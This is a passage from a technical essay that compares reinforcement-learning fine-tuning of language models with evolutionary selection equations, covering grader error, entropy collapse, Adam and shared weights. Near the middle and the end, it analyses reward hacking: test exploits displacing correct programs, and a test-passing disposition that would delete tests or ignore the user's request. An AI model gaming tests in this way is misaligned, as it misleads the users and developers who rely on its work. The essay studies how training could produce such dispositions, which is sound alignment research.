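Rad and colleagues compare this process to natural selection. But the replicator equation for two types contains p(1 − p), while the plain policy gradient contains its square, because the gradient passes through softmax twice. Dividing by σ offsets part of the extra factor. With a perfect grader, σ is the square root of p(1 − p), so p(1 − p) is left raised to the power 3/2. If 1% of responses are right, wrong ones lose probability at a rate of 0.0099 under the replicator equation with unstandardised rewards, 0.0001 under the plain gradient and 0.001 under this equation for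 GRPO.

The last figure is too high for groups of realistic size. In a group of eight, there is a 92% chance that no response is right, in which case all the rewards are equal and GRPO learns nothing from the group. Averaged over all possible groups of eight, the logit change is only about a quarter of what the equation predicts. When half the responses are right, it is 93% of the predicted change. Rad and colleagues treat small groups mainly as a source of random fluctuation, like genetic drift, but on hard problems small groups also reduce the average step.

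The experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems and tested it on 594 others. Randomly flipping the results of the program tests produced graders with chosen error rates. Each run used groups of eight, no KL penalty and 1,410 gradient steps, and each condition was repeated five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt.

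The last column below gives a rough prediction from the equation. It assumes that every problem starts at 12.8% and uses a learning speed chosen to match the perfect grader's result.

| Right responses passed | Wrong responses passed | J | Measured change (points) | Change from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | +8.0 | +8.0 (fitted) |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | +5.8 | +3.7 |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | +3.2 | +3.6 |
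| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | +1.8 | +1.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | +0.6 | 0 |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | −12.6 | −0.4 |

For graders that are no worse than chance, the equation does well for such a simple model. It even predicts the difference between the two graders with J = 0.3. Most responses are wrong at first, so a grader that passes no wrong responses rarely passes anything. Its rewards therefore have a small standard deviation, and dividing by it makes the steps larger. Rad and colleagues instead connect this result to their formulas for the end of training, when nearly all responses are right. Those formulas predict the opposite, that learning is faster with a grader that never fails a right response.

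For J = −0.1, the equation correctly predicts the direction of change but not its speed. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, a drop that would take roughly 2,000 times as many steps under the equation as the run had. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer responses, which the software cut off and scored as zero, making the grader even worse. If so, much of the collapse came from a process that the equation doesn't include.

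The paper's "rate, not fate" claim is also mostly untested. In the equation, accuracy eventually becomes perfect with any grader whose J is positive. After 1,410 steps, models trained with these graders had accuracies between 14.6% and 20.8%, and Rad and colleagues take no position on where longer runs would end. If training includes a KL penalty, the equation no longer leads to perfect or zero accuracy. The share of wrong responses instead settles below the reference model's if J is positive and above it if J is negative.

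The random flips also affected all wrong responses alike, whereas real graders tend to repeat the same mistakes. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 5% of the time, exploits a gap in the tests 20% of the time and fails otherwise. The grader passes every correct program and every exploit, so its false-positive rate is 0.2 / 0.95, or 21%, and J is 0.79. But correct programs and exploits receive the same reward, and under the plain gradient the more common of two equally rewarded types takes over. Exploits would therefore displace correct programs, and accuracy would end near zero even though J was positive at the start.

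### Two personas in one model

A second group of experiments tested whether training selects among whole ways of behaving. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* used a model built to fit the theory as closely as possible. The researchers wrote answers to multiple-choice science questions for two personas and put a label, A or B, in front of each question. "Alice" answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. Both start by giving their name, so each response shows which persona produced it.

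They first trained Gemma 3 1B, a model with one billion parameters, to imitate 1,500 such responses, half from each persona. The model then answered as Alice or Bob with roughly equal probability. Next they ran reinforcement learning on 480 questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. In the mixture equation, each persona is a type whose share is a softmax of its own logit. Alice receives more reward on these questions, so her share should approach 1.

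This happened in all five runs. Accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, while accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to 0. The questions were the same apart from the label, so the model still had the knowledge it needed. Training on questions labelled B, rather than A, selected Bob and reversed the result.

If Alice's share doubles, accuracy on A should double too, but 0.63 is only about one and a half times 0.40. The researchers traced this shortfall to measuring accuracy at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most probable token, so a slight preference for one name becomes a certain choice. In preliminary runs with ordinary random sampling, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60.

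The result also held for three other models, the largest being Gemma 3 27B, and for a version that used two kinds of question instead of the two labels. Accuracy on the untrained kind fell to zero in all these runs. It did not always fall that far when other features distinguished the personas. In one variant, one persona reasoned in English and the other in Chinese, and after training on B the model sometimes reverted to English on A and answered correctly.

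A harder test of the prediction used 20 personas and six labels. Each persona answered questions with three of the labels and refused the rest. When the researchers trained on labels A, D and F, the one persona that answered all three took over. Accuracy reached about 60% on those labels and was zero on the other three.

These outcomes show strong selection but don't distinguish between the learning rules, because the replicator equation, Hedge and the plain gradient all predict that a single best type takes over. Another experiment comes closer to separating them. Three personas answered questions dated up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively, and refused later ones. They made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the imitation data. The researchers then trained on questions dated 2025, which the last two personas answer equally well.

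If these two started at exactly three to one, the replicator equation could not raise the 2025 persona above 75%, but the plain gradient could. The 2025 persona reached 81%, which slightly favours the plain gradient, although the replicator equation could also produce that figure from a starting ratio of a little over four to one. Training on 2026 questions then raised the 2026 persona to 96%. Accuracy on questions dated 2027 stayed at zero throughout because no persona answered them.

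The Price equation helps describe what happened to the questions labelled B. Refusing them never earned or lost reward during training on A. Refusal spread because it belonged to the same persona as the rewarded answers, as a functionless stretch of DNA can spread with a resistance gene. In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* correct answers on A and selection *of* refusals on B. The researchers created these fixed bundles of behaviour on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary models consist of them.

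### Why diversity falls

Entropy, which is zero when only one type remains, usually drops early in training on problems with checkable answers. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

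To explain the loss, they derived a formula for the change in entropy. Entropy is H = −Σ πᵢ log πᵢ, and a small change in the probabilities changes it by

ΔH ≈ −Σ Δπᵢ log πᵢ

The logarithms change too, but their effect cancels because the probabilities still add up to one. Softmax turns logit changes Δzᵢ into Δπᵢ = πᵢ(Δzᵢ − average Δz). With this substitution, the sum becomes a covariance:

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz)

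The logit change is ηA for the natural gradient and ηπA for the plain gradient, where A is the advantage. This gives two versions:

- natural gradient: ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, A)
- plain gradient: ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, πA)

The first is Price's selection term with −log π as the trait and η in place of one over the average fitness. The trait changes during the step, but the transmission term vanishes for small steps.

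In the running example, the best type, Y, is less common than X, so entropy rises from its starting value of 0.898, at a rate of 0.254 under the natural gradient and 0.126 under the plain one. If X and Y swap rewards, the most common type is also the best, and entropy falls, at a rate of 0.394 under the natural gradient and 0.149 under the plain one. Language models in training are usually closer to the second case, because their more probable responses are more often right.

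*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives how a single sampled token affects entropy. Under its formula, rewarding X in the running example lowers entropy by 0.134 per unit of step size, while rewarding Y raises it by 0.190 and rewarding Z by 0.238. Multiplying each effect by its type's advantage and averaging over the policy gives 0.126 again. The paper also proves that the effects average to zero if every sampled token gets the same reward signal. A lasting fall in entropy therefore requires a link between how probable tokens are and how well they do, or something else in the algorithm that favours common tokens.

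Cui and colleagues tested the plain-gradient version on Qwen2.5-7B. They write in their abstract that the covariance and the entropy changes "matched exactly", but the experiment shows only similar trends. Both were large early in training and then levelled off, and the covariance stayed positive. These trends are weak evidence for the formula, because many quantities change quickly at the start of training and slowly later. Cui and colleagues also divided each response's log-probability by its length, a step that is not in the formula.

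A stricter check is whether entropy drops most at the steps where the covariance is largest. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) recorded both versions of the covariance in five training set-ups with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The rank correlations with the drop in entropy were generally small. They suggest that the optimiser is the cause, since the formula assumes plain gradient steps and they trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. This remains a hypothesis, because they didn't repeat the runs with plain gradient steps.

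The formula is better at predicting the direction of large effects. High-probability tokens appear most often in sampled responses, so rewarding what the model samples should lower entropy and penalising it should raise it. Jin and colleagues trained one model only on tokens with zero or positive advantages and another only on tokens with zero or negative advantages. Entropy ended at 0.015 in the first and 0.88 in the second.

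The equations also make a clear prediction when the reward is the model's own confidence, log π. The covariance in the natural-gradient version then becomes the variance of log π, which can't be negative. Entropy therefore can't rise, for the same reason that selection alone can't lower average fitness in Fisher's theorem. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument and reports training runs that rewarded several measures of confidence. The equation correctly describes the growth in confidence, but growing confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Accuracy on mathematics problems generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, in some cases to below where it had started, although a specialised mathematics model kept improving.

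Entropy depends on the limits that PPO and GRPO put on changes in a token's probability, as well as on reward. Park, Kim and colleagues found in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the limit on increases lowers entropy, while the limit on decreases raises it. When Jin and colleagues loosened the limit on increases from the usual 20% to 28%, entropy at the end of training was 0.54 instead of 0.018. A small change to the algorithm can therefore affect entropy more than the covariance between reward and probability does.

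### Using the covariance to preserve diversity

Cui and colleagues also used the formula to design two methods for keeping entropy up. *Clip-Cov* ignores the gradients of a small share of tokens with high covariance, and *KL-Cov* penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for the verl training library, gives average scores on seven mathematics tests. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 38.6, Clip-Cov 40.4 and KL-Cov 40.6. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the scores were 45.8, 50.3 and 52.2.

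Better scores show that the methods can help, but not that covariance is the reason. Ignoring some rewarded tokens might help regardless of which ones are ignored. Jin and colleagues tested this by ignoring the same share of tokens as Clip-Cov, but picking them at random from those with positive advantages. The table shows averages over five mathematics tests.

| Method | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 64 attempts | Final entropy |
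|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.0% | 71.3% | 0.018 |
| Clip-Cov | 45.0% | 75.8% | 0.209 |
| Random choice of tokens | 44.9% | 73.1% | 0.058 |

Clip-Cov, which chooses tokens by covariance, preserved more entropy than choosing them at random did, as the formula predicts. The choice made no difference to average accuracy, and neither method beat ordinary GRPO on that measure. Clip-Cov solved more problems at least once than random choice did, but three extra problems on two 30-problem contests account for 2.0 points of its 2.7-point lead, so the lead could easily be chance.

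Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve relating performance R to entropy H, R = −a exp(H) + b, where a and b depend on the model and the data. From the first 36 training steps, they could predict performance over the next 200 to within about one percentage point. On this account, a model improves by losing entropy and stops improving when none is left. They limited the claim to training without measures to control entropy and noted that other researchers had seen different patterns.

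When Jin and colleagues adjusted training to hold entropy near its starting value, accuracy still rose, and on one contest it ended higher than without the adjustment. Low entropy doesn't always mean poor performance. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods, including one called GTPO that drove entropy almost to zero early in training. The seven-billion-parameter model trained with GTPO still solved 71.0% of the problems on MATH500, a standard mathematics test.

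In the same comparison, Clip-Cov gave the best average score of all the methods for a three-billion-parameter model, but its run with a seven-billion-parameter model collapsed. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2%, and it never recovered. The responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Around then, most updates contained no differences in reward, probably because every response in most groups failed. Without those differences, the model had nothing to learn from and Clip-Cov had nothing to act on.

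*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a more successful run that trained a model to carry out tasks as an agent. Earlier attempts to control entropy had failed, but with Clip-Cov, entropy settled into a band and drifted slowly down from about 0.73 to 0.64. Accuracy on single-step questions improved over the same period. Clip-Cov had to ignore only about one token in 5,000. The two runs differ in task and settings, so they don't show what makes Clip-Cov stable, but the collapse in the other run shows that controlling covariance doesn't always prevent failure.

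### An identity inside a training method

Unlike the predictions above, the Price equation can't turn out false, because it holds for any change in a population. PRICE-RL (2026), a reinforcement learning method for protein design, splits each training update into a selection part and a transmission part. The two parts have to add up to the total change whether the new proteins are better or worse, so the fact that they do is not evidence that the method works.

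The split between selection and transmission also depends on what counts as a type. Suppose a model's protein designs fall into three families with the shares and rewards of X, Y and Z, and that the reward is now a family's average stability. An update changes the shares to 0.495, 0.401 and 0.104, and average stability within family Y falls by 0.3. Selection then contributes about +0.20 and transmission −0.12. But if every protein sequence is its own type, each type has a fixed stability, and the whole change of +0.08 counts as selection, even though the model and its outputs are the same.

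A split by families could still be useful, for example by helping engineers notice that a successful family is getting worse from within. Benchmark scores can help to show whether the split improves training, but a high score alone would reflect the whole method, including the starting model, the reward and the amount of computation. To attribute an improvement to the split, researchers would have to compare the method with an otherwise identical version that doesn't use it, much as Jin and colleagues compared Clip-Cov with a random choice of tokens.

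## Where shared weights, optimisers and missing variation break the match

Apart from the Price equation, the equivalences assume that each type has its own logit, that the optimiser applies the gradient unchanged, that samples come from the current policy, and that there are enough samples for averages to describe a single run. Language-model training meets these assumptions only partly or not at all.

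### How one response's reward moves another

Under the plain policy gradient, the parameters move at the rate Σ π(b)A(b)s(b), where s(b) lists the scores of type b, one for each parameter. To get the change in the log-probability of type a, multiply each parameter's change by a's score for it and add up the products:

d log π(a)/dt = Σ π(b) A(b) K(a, b), summed over b

The *kernel* K(a, b) is the inner product of the two lists of scores. If it is positive, rewarding b also raises the probability of a. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) similarly splits the influence of one training example on another into similarity, normalisation and prediction gap, and applies the result to methods including GRPO.

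To match the replicator equation, the right-hand side must equal A(a). It does if K(a, a) = 1/π(a) and K(a, b) = 0 whenever a and b are different types. Adding the same constant to every value of K changes nothing, because the probability-weighted advantages sum to zero.

A policy with too few parameters can't meet this condition. Suppose the only parameter, θ, adds the same amount to the logits of Y and Z. These two types have a combined probability of 0.4, so the score is 0.6 for each of them and −0.4 for X. The gradient is

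0.6 × 1 × (−0.4) + 0.3 × 3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.39

The natural gradient divides this by the variance of the score, 0.24, and gets 1.625. The probabilities then change at these rates:

| Type | Replicator equation | Natural gradient, shared θ | Plain gradient, shared θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | −0.39 | −0.39 | −0.0936 |
| Y | 0.405 | 0.2925 | 0.0702 |
| Z | −0.015 | 0.0975 | 0.0234 |

Z gains probability under both gradients, although its reward is below average. Under the plain gradient, its log-probability rises at a rate of 0.234. By the kernel equation, this rate is the sum of 0.1458 from Y's advantage, 0.0936 from X's disadvantage and −0.0054 from Z's own advantage.

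This effect is separate from that of the extra factor of π, which also raised Z. The natural gradient removes that factor, but here it raises Z four times as fast as the plain gradient does.

### The part of reward that the parameters can express

The natural gradient still performs a kind of selection here, but on altered rewards. These come from fitting the advantages as a linear function of the score, with each type weighted by its probability. The slope is 1.625, so the fitted advantages are −0.65 for X and 0.975 for Y and Z. Putting these into the replicator equation gives exactly the natural-gradient column of the table.

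For any number of parameters, the natural gradient follows the replicator equation with each advantage replaced by its best linear fit from the scores. The residuals of this fit are uncorrelated with every score, so they do not affect any parameter's update. Geometrically, the natural gradient is a *projection* of the replicator direction onto the directions in which the policy can move, which gives the closest available direction under the Fisher–Rao metric.

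In the example, the parameter can represent X being worse than the other two, but not Y being better than Z. Expected reward rises at a rate of 0.634, compared with 0.8025 under the replicator equation. The first rate is 79% of the second, which is also the share of the variance in reward that the fit explains. If training continues, X dies out while Y and Z stay at three to one, so expected reward approaches 2.625 instead of 3.

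Frank uses a similar regression to derive his law, and the unexplained part of fitness drops out there too. This doesn't affect the average trait. The combined share of Y and Z, for instance, rises at 0.39 under both the replicator equation and the natural gradient. But in a real population, the unexplained part still determines which types gain, so Y would displace Z even if nobody had measured the trait that separates them. With shared weights, a difference that the parameters can't express has no effect.

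A large network has billions of parameters, so it may fit the advantages of all the responses in a batch. The limit on what it can fit matters more for responses outside the batch, which are far more numerous.

### Is the spillover a form of mutation?

Z's unexpected gain can appear in either term of the Price equation, depending on how fitness is defined. If fitness means reward, selection changes Z's share at a rate of −0.015 and the transmission term contains the remaining 0.1125, as if some of Y's offspring had mutated into Z. Y's gain falls short of the replicator rate by the same 0.1125. If fitness means the factor by which a type's probability actually changed, the whole 0.0975 is selection and transmission is zero, so Z counts as fit despite its low reward.

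The spillover could also be counted in a third way, as part of the metric, which is a separate term in Frank's law. The Lande equation describes how selection for longer bodies also deepened birds' beaks, because the two traits were correlated. A parameter shared by two responses links them in much the same way. All three accounts give the correct total, so the arithmetic is no reason to prefer one over the others.

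To predict what training will do, it is better to treat spillover between responses as a correlated response than as mutation, because the two suggest different predictions. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (Farzulla, 2026) sets out a version of the replicator equation in which a fixed table gives the proportion of each type's offspring that turn into every other type. This flow between types generally continues when all types are equally fit, and it can fill a type whose share is zero. But spillover stops when all rewards are equal, because every advantage is then zero, and it cannot raise a probability from zero, because it only multiplies existing probabilities.

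### What Adam does to the covariance

Adam divides its running average of gradients by the square root of its running average of their squares, separately for each parameter. On the first step, both averages contain only one gradient, g, so the step is g/|g|, the sign of the gradient. The step therefore keeps the sign of the covariance but not its size. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses this fact to define the direction in which fine-tuning first moves a model.

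Suppose a policy has one parameter for Y's logit and another for Z's, while X's logit is fixed. The covariances with reward are 0.405 for Y and −0.015 for Z. The table compares several rules, each with a learning rate of 1 and the average reward as baseline.

| Rule | Y's parameter | Z's parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.405 | −0.015 |
| Adam, first step, exact gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Adam, long averages over single samples | 0.751 | −0.151 |
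| Sign of each single sample, averaged | 1 | 0.2 |
| Natural gradient | 2 | 0.5 |

Adam's first step points 43 degrees away from the plain gradient. It takes as much probability from Z as from X, although X is six times as common and has a much worse advantage. With long averages, the angle shrinks to about 9 degrees. *Dissecting Adam* (2017) separates Adam's step into a sign and a factor that reduces the step for noisy parameters. The values 0.751 and 0.151 are such factors.

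The fourth row shows Adam without running averages, which is sign descent, as *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) notes. With one sample per step, Z's parameter rises whenever the learner takes X, which happens 60% of the time, and falls otherwise. It therefore rises on average, even though the covariance is negative. Sampling no longer gives an unbiased estimate of the direction, because taking the sign of each sample's gradient discards its size.

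Adam's step also depends on the choice of coordinates. If the two parameters are rotated by 45 degrees, the model can still represent the same policies, but Adam's first step now raises Y's logit by 1.41 and leaves Z's unchanged.

Adam does not approximate the natural gradient in this example either. The natural gradient raises Z's parameter because Z earns more than X, the type with the fixed logit. Adam's separate step sizes for each parameter are positive, so they can change the size of the plain gradient's −0.015 but not its sign. *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) reports a similar result from tests on neural networks. Adam stayed badly misaligned with the natural gradient yet reduced the loss faster than all the alternatives, and the paper describes sign descent as a better model of Adam.

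Engineers can avoid the problem by not using Adam. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) matched or beat AdamW in reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, across several models and algorithms. SGD changed fewer than 0.02% of the parameters, and adding momentum often made results worse. The covariance formula describes plain SGD steps much better than AdamW steps, but AdamW remains the usual choice.

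A tiny learning rate doesn't guarantee a tiny change in the policy. Wang and colleagues drop the second-order terms from their entropy formula because learning rates are around one millionth. But Adam applies that rate to each parameter, so in a model with three billion parameters, moving each by one millionth gives a step with a total length of about 0.055. The resulting change in the probabilities depends on the kernel as well as the learning rate.

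### Clipping and samples from another policy

The limits that PPO and GRPO put on changes in probability have no effect right after sampling, because no probability has changed yet, but they matter when developers make several updates with the same batch.

Suppose the first updates have moved the probabilities of X, Y and Z from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.53, 0.37 and 0.10. Y's probability is now 23% above its old value, past the usual limit of 20%, so Y's term drops out of the gradient. This cuts the gradient for Y's parameter from 0.448 to 0.133 and changes Z's from −0.029 to +0.021. The largest remaining term is the penalty on X, which pushes up the parameters of both Y and Z.

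Clipping can also change the policy when reward and score have zero covariance. Park and colleagues analyse random rewards that are independent of the response and symmetric around zero. The ordinary part of the entropy change is then zero, so only the effects of the two clipping limits remain. Plain REINFORCE would avoid this bias, but they describe it as less stable and less sample-efficient. Rad and colleagues show that clipping doesn't affect the leading term of the average change if steps are small compared with the limits and every group is freshly sampled. The two results are compatible because clipping only takes effect once probabilities have moved far enough to reach a limit.

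The covariance formula also assumes that the policy being updated generated the samples. Otherwise the average score is not zero. Suppose the learner has probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the program that generates responses uses 0.65, 0.27 and 0.08. If every response earns a reward of 1 and there is no baseline, the covariance is zero, yet the logits move by 0.05, −0.03 and −0.02 on average, towards the generator's policy. Adding a baseline then changes the average update as well as the noise.

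Such mismatches occur in practice because developers often use different software for generating responses and for training. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) finds that these mismatches can make entropy explode. Setting the net advantage to zero only delayed the explosion, while corrections on the learner's side prevented it in runs of 100 steps.

### Responses that never turn up

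Under the replicator equation, as under Bayes' rule, a share of zero stays at zero. Rad and colleagues conclude that training with checkable rewards can sharpen the reasoning a model already has but can't reliably extend its abilities beyond that. Softmax gives every response a nonzero probability, but in practice training only rewards responses that appear in a sample.

With groups of 64 samples per prompt, a one-in-a-million response appears about once in 15,600 groups. Most runs use each prompt only a few times. Rad and colleagues went through their problems twice with groups of eight, so the model had 16 attempts at each.

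*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) puts the threshold at roughly one over the group size, and argues that a response whose probability is far below that gets almost no signal and can't recover. This describes a normal run well, but it isn't strictly true. If a response appears once in a group of 64 and is the only correct one, it gets a GRPO weight of about 7.9. This signal is rare but strong, and over enough groups it adds up to the expected amount.

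Meanwhile, updates based on other responses may push the rare one down. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this can happen. An update is active only if the group contains both right and wrong responses. If a share μ of responses is right and a share τ uses some rare correct method, the chance of an active update that misses the rare method in a group of N is

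(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, the chance that a group produces an update but misses the rare method is 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight, 53% for groups of 64 and 0.6% for groups of 512. Small groups often produce no update and very large ones usually include the rare method, so the chance is highest for medium-sized groups, which are the most common in practice.

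Plyusov and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. On a mathematics contest, GRPO with groups of eight responses did better on the first attempt than with groups of two, but solved fewer problems within 256 attempts. They then gave less weight to groups in which most responses were right. For a seven-billion-parameter model with groups of eight, this raised the average share of mathematics problems solved within 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%.

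Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, increased the group size instead. They split one update's effect on the total probability of correct tokens into three parts. Two of them, from sampled correct and sampled incorrect tokens, are never negative. The third, from unsampled tokens, can be positive or negative but shrinks as the group grows. In their experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had stopped improving after 3,000 steps with 16 responses per prompt, and more training of the same kind made it worse. With 512 responses per prompt, it improved again. A response with a probability of one in a thousand appears in 1.6% of groups of 16 but 40% of groups of 512. A response with a probability of one in a million appears in only 0.05% of groups of 512.

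Both papers' formulas and simulations give each action its own logit, which excludes spillover. Wang and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, raising one token's logit lowers every other token's probability by the same percentage. Training therefore can't favour one unsampled response over another. With GRPO, too, an unsampled response's logit doesn't change, so its probability changes only through normalisation.

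With shared weights, training can make a response more likely without ever sampling it. Suppose a correct solution needs six steps and the model takes each one with a probability of 0.1, so the whole solution has a probability of one in a million. If training on other problems raises each step's probability to 0.5, the solution's probability rises to 1.6%, even if it has never been sampled. About 63% of groups of 64 responses will then contain it, and ordinary selection can act on it. Selection among whole responses can't produce this initial rise, because it doesn't credit a response for the success of its parts elsewhere.

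For the same reason, the support barrier is weaker in a network than in the equations. How much weaker depends on which responses the kernel links, and spillover can raise the probability of an unsampled bad response as easily as that of a good one.

### Genetic drift and equal rewards

When all types are equally fit, genetic drift continues until only one type remains. Each type's chance of being the one that remains equals its initial share of the population, as with the Cross learners that chose between two equally good actions.

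When all rewards are equal, REINFORCE leaves the policy unchanged if the baseline equals the common reward. GRPO also leaves it unchanged. Without a baseline, each REINFORCE update raises the probability of the action the learner happened to take, so the logits wander at random.

Rad and colleagues show that sampling noise in the average score of a group of G responses has exactly the same covariance matrix as one generation of drift in a population of G. But in a softmax policy with separate logits, this noise changes the logits, and softmax then shrinks its effect on the probabilities of rare types. With two actions, a reward of 1, a learning rate of 1 and groups of 64, the random change in the probability of a type that starts at 1% has a standard deviation of about 0.012 under drift and 0.00025 under REINFORCE. A population of 64 would also have a 53% chance of losing that type in one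 generation, while softmax never removes a type completely.

Drift does not change a type's average share across many populations, but noise in the logits moves average probabilities towards equality. For example, if actions Y and Z have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and both give a reward of 3, one update with a learning rate of 0.1 and no baseline lowers Y's average probability to 0.747.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) considers several good actions with a reward of 1 and a bad one with a reward of 0. It states that, without a KL penalty, both REINFORCE and GRPO end up with a single good action with certainty. The proof has a gap. It needs an upper limit on the average of exp(−u), where u is the leading action's gain in logit over a rival, but derives only a lower limit on the average of exp(u). With two equally rewarded actions and no baseline, the difference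 between the logits keeps returning to zero. The policy therefore spends ever longer periods near one action or the other but never settles. In a run of realistic length, this would be hard to tell from fixation.

If some responses still fail, noise has a larger effect. Lochab and colleagues trained a small softmax policy with three correct outputs, all equally likely at the start. With exact gradients, they would have stayed equally likely. With GRPO's samples, one got ahead by chance, and the extra factor of π then increased its lead until it took over. Drift would also have broken the tie, but it wouldn't then have favoured the leader.

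### Which assumptions training meets

| Assumption | Equivalences that need it | Does language-model training meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Each response has its own logit | Natural gradient as replicator equation or Hedge; the rates for the plain gradient | No. Weights are shared, so rewards spill over. |
| Step length measured by change in probabilities | Policy gradient as replicator equation | No. Neither the plain gradient nor Adam does this. |
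| Optimiser applies the gradient unchanged | Average REINFORCE update as a covariance | Usually not, because of AdamW. Nearly, with plain gradient descent and no clipping. |
| Samples come from the current policy | REINFORCE as a covariance; neutral baseline | Nearly, on the first update with each batch. Less so on later ones. |
| Small steps | Replicator equation as the limit of Cross's rule, linear weights and selection | Often, but a small learning rate alone doesn't ensure it. |
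| Many samples per prompt | Deterministic equations as a description of one run | Rarely. Groups often have 8 to 64 responses. |
| Every type gets a chance to earn its reward | Growth of rare but good types | No. Most possible responses never appear. |
| The learner sees the payoff of every option | Hedge's regret guarantee | No. It sees rewards only for sampled responses. |
| A type's reward doesn't depend on the other types | Bayesian updating as selection | Yes for a fixed grader's raw rewards. No for GRPO's standardised ones. |

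## What the parallels support in arguments about AI risk

Set out as premises, the argument that Yudkowsky and Soares draw from evolution runs:

1. Natural selection favoured reproductive success.
2. It produced humans, who do not aim at reproductive success.
3. Training resembles natural selection in the relevant respect.
4. So training may produce systems that do not aim at what their developers rewarded.

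The mathematical parallels between learning and selection are relevant only to the third premise, because the first two are about biology alone.

### Disputes about the biology

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* calls the first premise a verbal shorthand that is technically incorrect. The Price equation fits this view, because fitness in the equation is only a measure of how much each type multiplied. At any given time, selection favoured particular traits, such as hunger or a taste for sweet things, and people still have those traits. The essay's alternative title therefore suggests that evolution is evidence of "robust rather than fragile generalization".

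This correction is fair, but it offers developers little reassurance. People still have a taste for sugar, even though it now harms them. A model would fail in the same way if it kept the behaviors that earned reward after they stopped serving their purpose.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes the second premise on the grounds that humans are an enormous success by evolution's own measure. Humans can be successful in this sense even if hardly anyone aims to leave descendants. *humans aren't fitness maximizers* separates two claims that people often confuse. The modest claim is that humans regularly trade genetic fitness off against other things they value. The stronger claim is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness. The second premise requires only the modest claim,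 and the size of the human population is no objection to that. Population size does count somewhat against the stronger claim, because it shows that a species can score highly on evolution's measure for a long time even when its members aim at other things.

### What the resemblance has to include

Suppose two human ancestors eat the same ripe fruit, one because it likes the taste and the other because it has worked out that sugar will help it raise more children. They leave equally many offspring, so selection can't favour either motive. The taste came first, since no early animal could have done the calculation. When refined sugar became cheap much later, the two motives would have led to different diets.

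The equations account for the tie between the two motives. They don't explain why the taste arose and the calculation didn't, or what either motive would lead to in a supermarket. Training would repeat the outcome only if it also resembled evolution in these respects.

Two results carry over from evolutionary theory to training. Behaviour that earns above-average reward tends to become more common, though softmax and shared weights produce exceptions. And when two dispositions earn equal reward in training, selection favours neither, however much they differ outside training.

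### Equal reward, different dispositions

Suppose a model learning to write programs is rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests. One disposition is to do what the user asked, and another is to make the tests pass. With perfect tests, both earn the same reward on every problem, even if the second would delete the tests given the chance. Their ratio stays fixed under the replicator equation, while the plain gradient favours whichever is already more common.

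Now suppose the tests for 2% of the problems contain mistakes, so that only a program that ignores the user's request can pass. The test-passing disposition then earns 0.02 more on average. If it starts out 24 times rarer than the other one, it needs this long to draw level, with a learning rate of 1 and a separate logit for each disposition:

| Reward gap | Replicator equation | Plain policy gradient |
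|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 15 |
| 0.02 | 159 | 758 |

A small flaw in the grader therefore determines the outcome if there is enough training; otherwise the initial shares do. The calculation also assumes that the model tries the exploit at some point. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning certain kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them.

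Shared weights can favour one disposition over another even when both earn exactly the same reward. Suppose a model trains on 50 tasks, and the logit of the rewarded behaviour in task i is g + hᵢ, where g is shared by all tasks and hᵢ is specific to task i. Each update raises g and that task's hᵢ by the same amount. After one update per task, g has risen 50 times as much as any hᵢ. A disposition that works through g has therefore gained far more influence than 50 separate habits, although both produce the same rewarded behaviour. It also carries over to a fifty-first task, where the habits have no effect.

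This favours general dispositions over narrow ones, regardless of whether they are good. For example, "do what the user wants" and "get the highest score" are both general.

### What follows from the equations, and from breaking them

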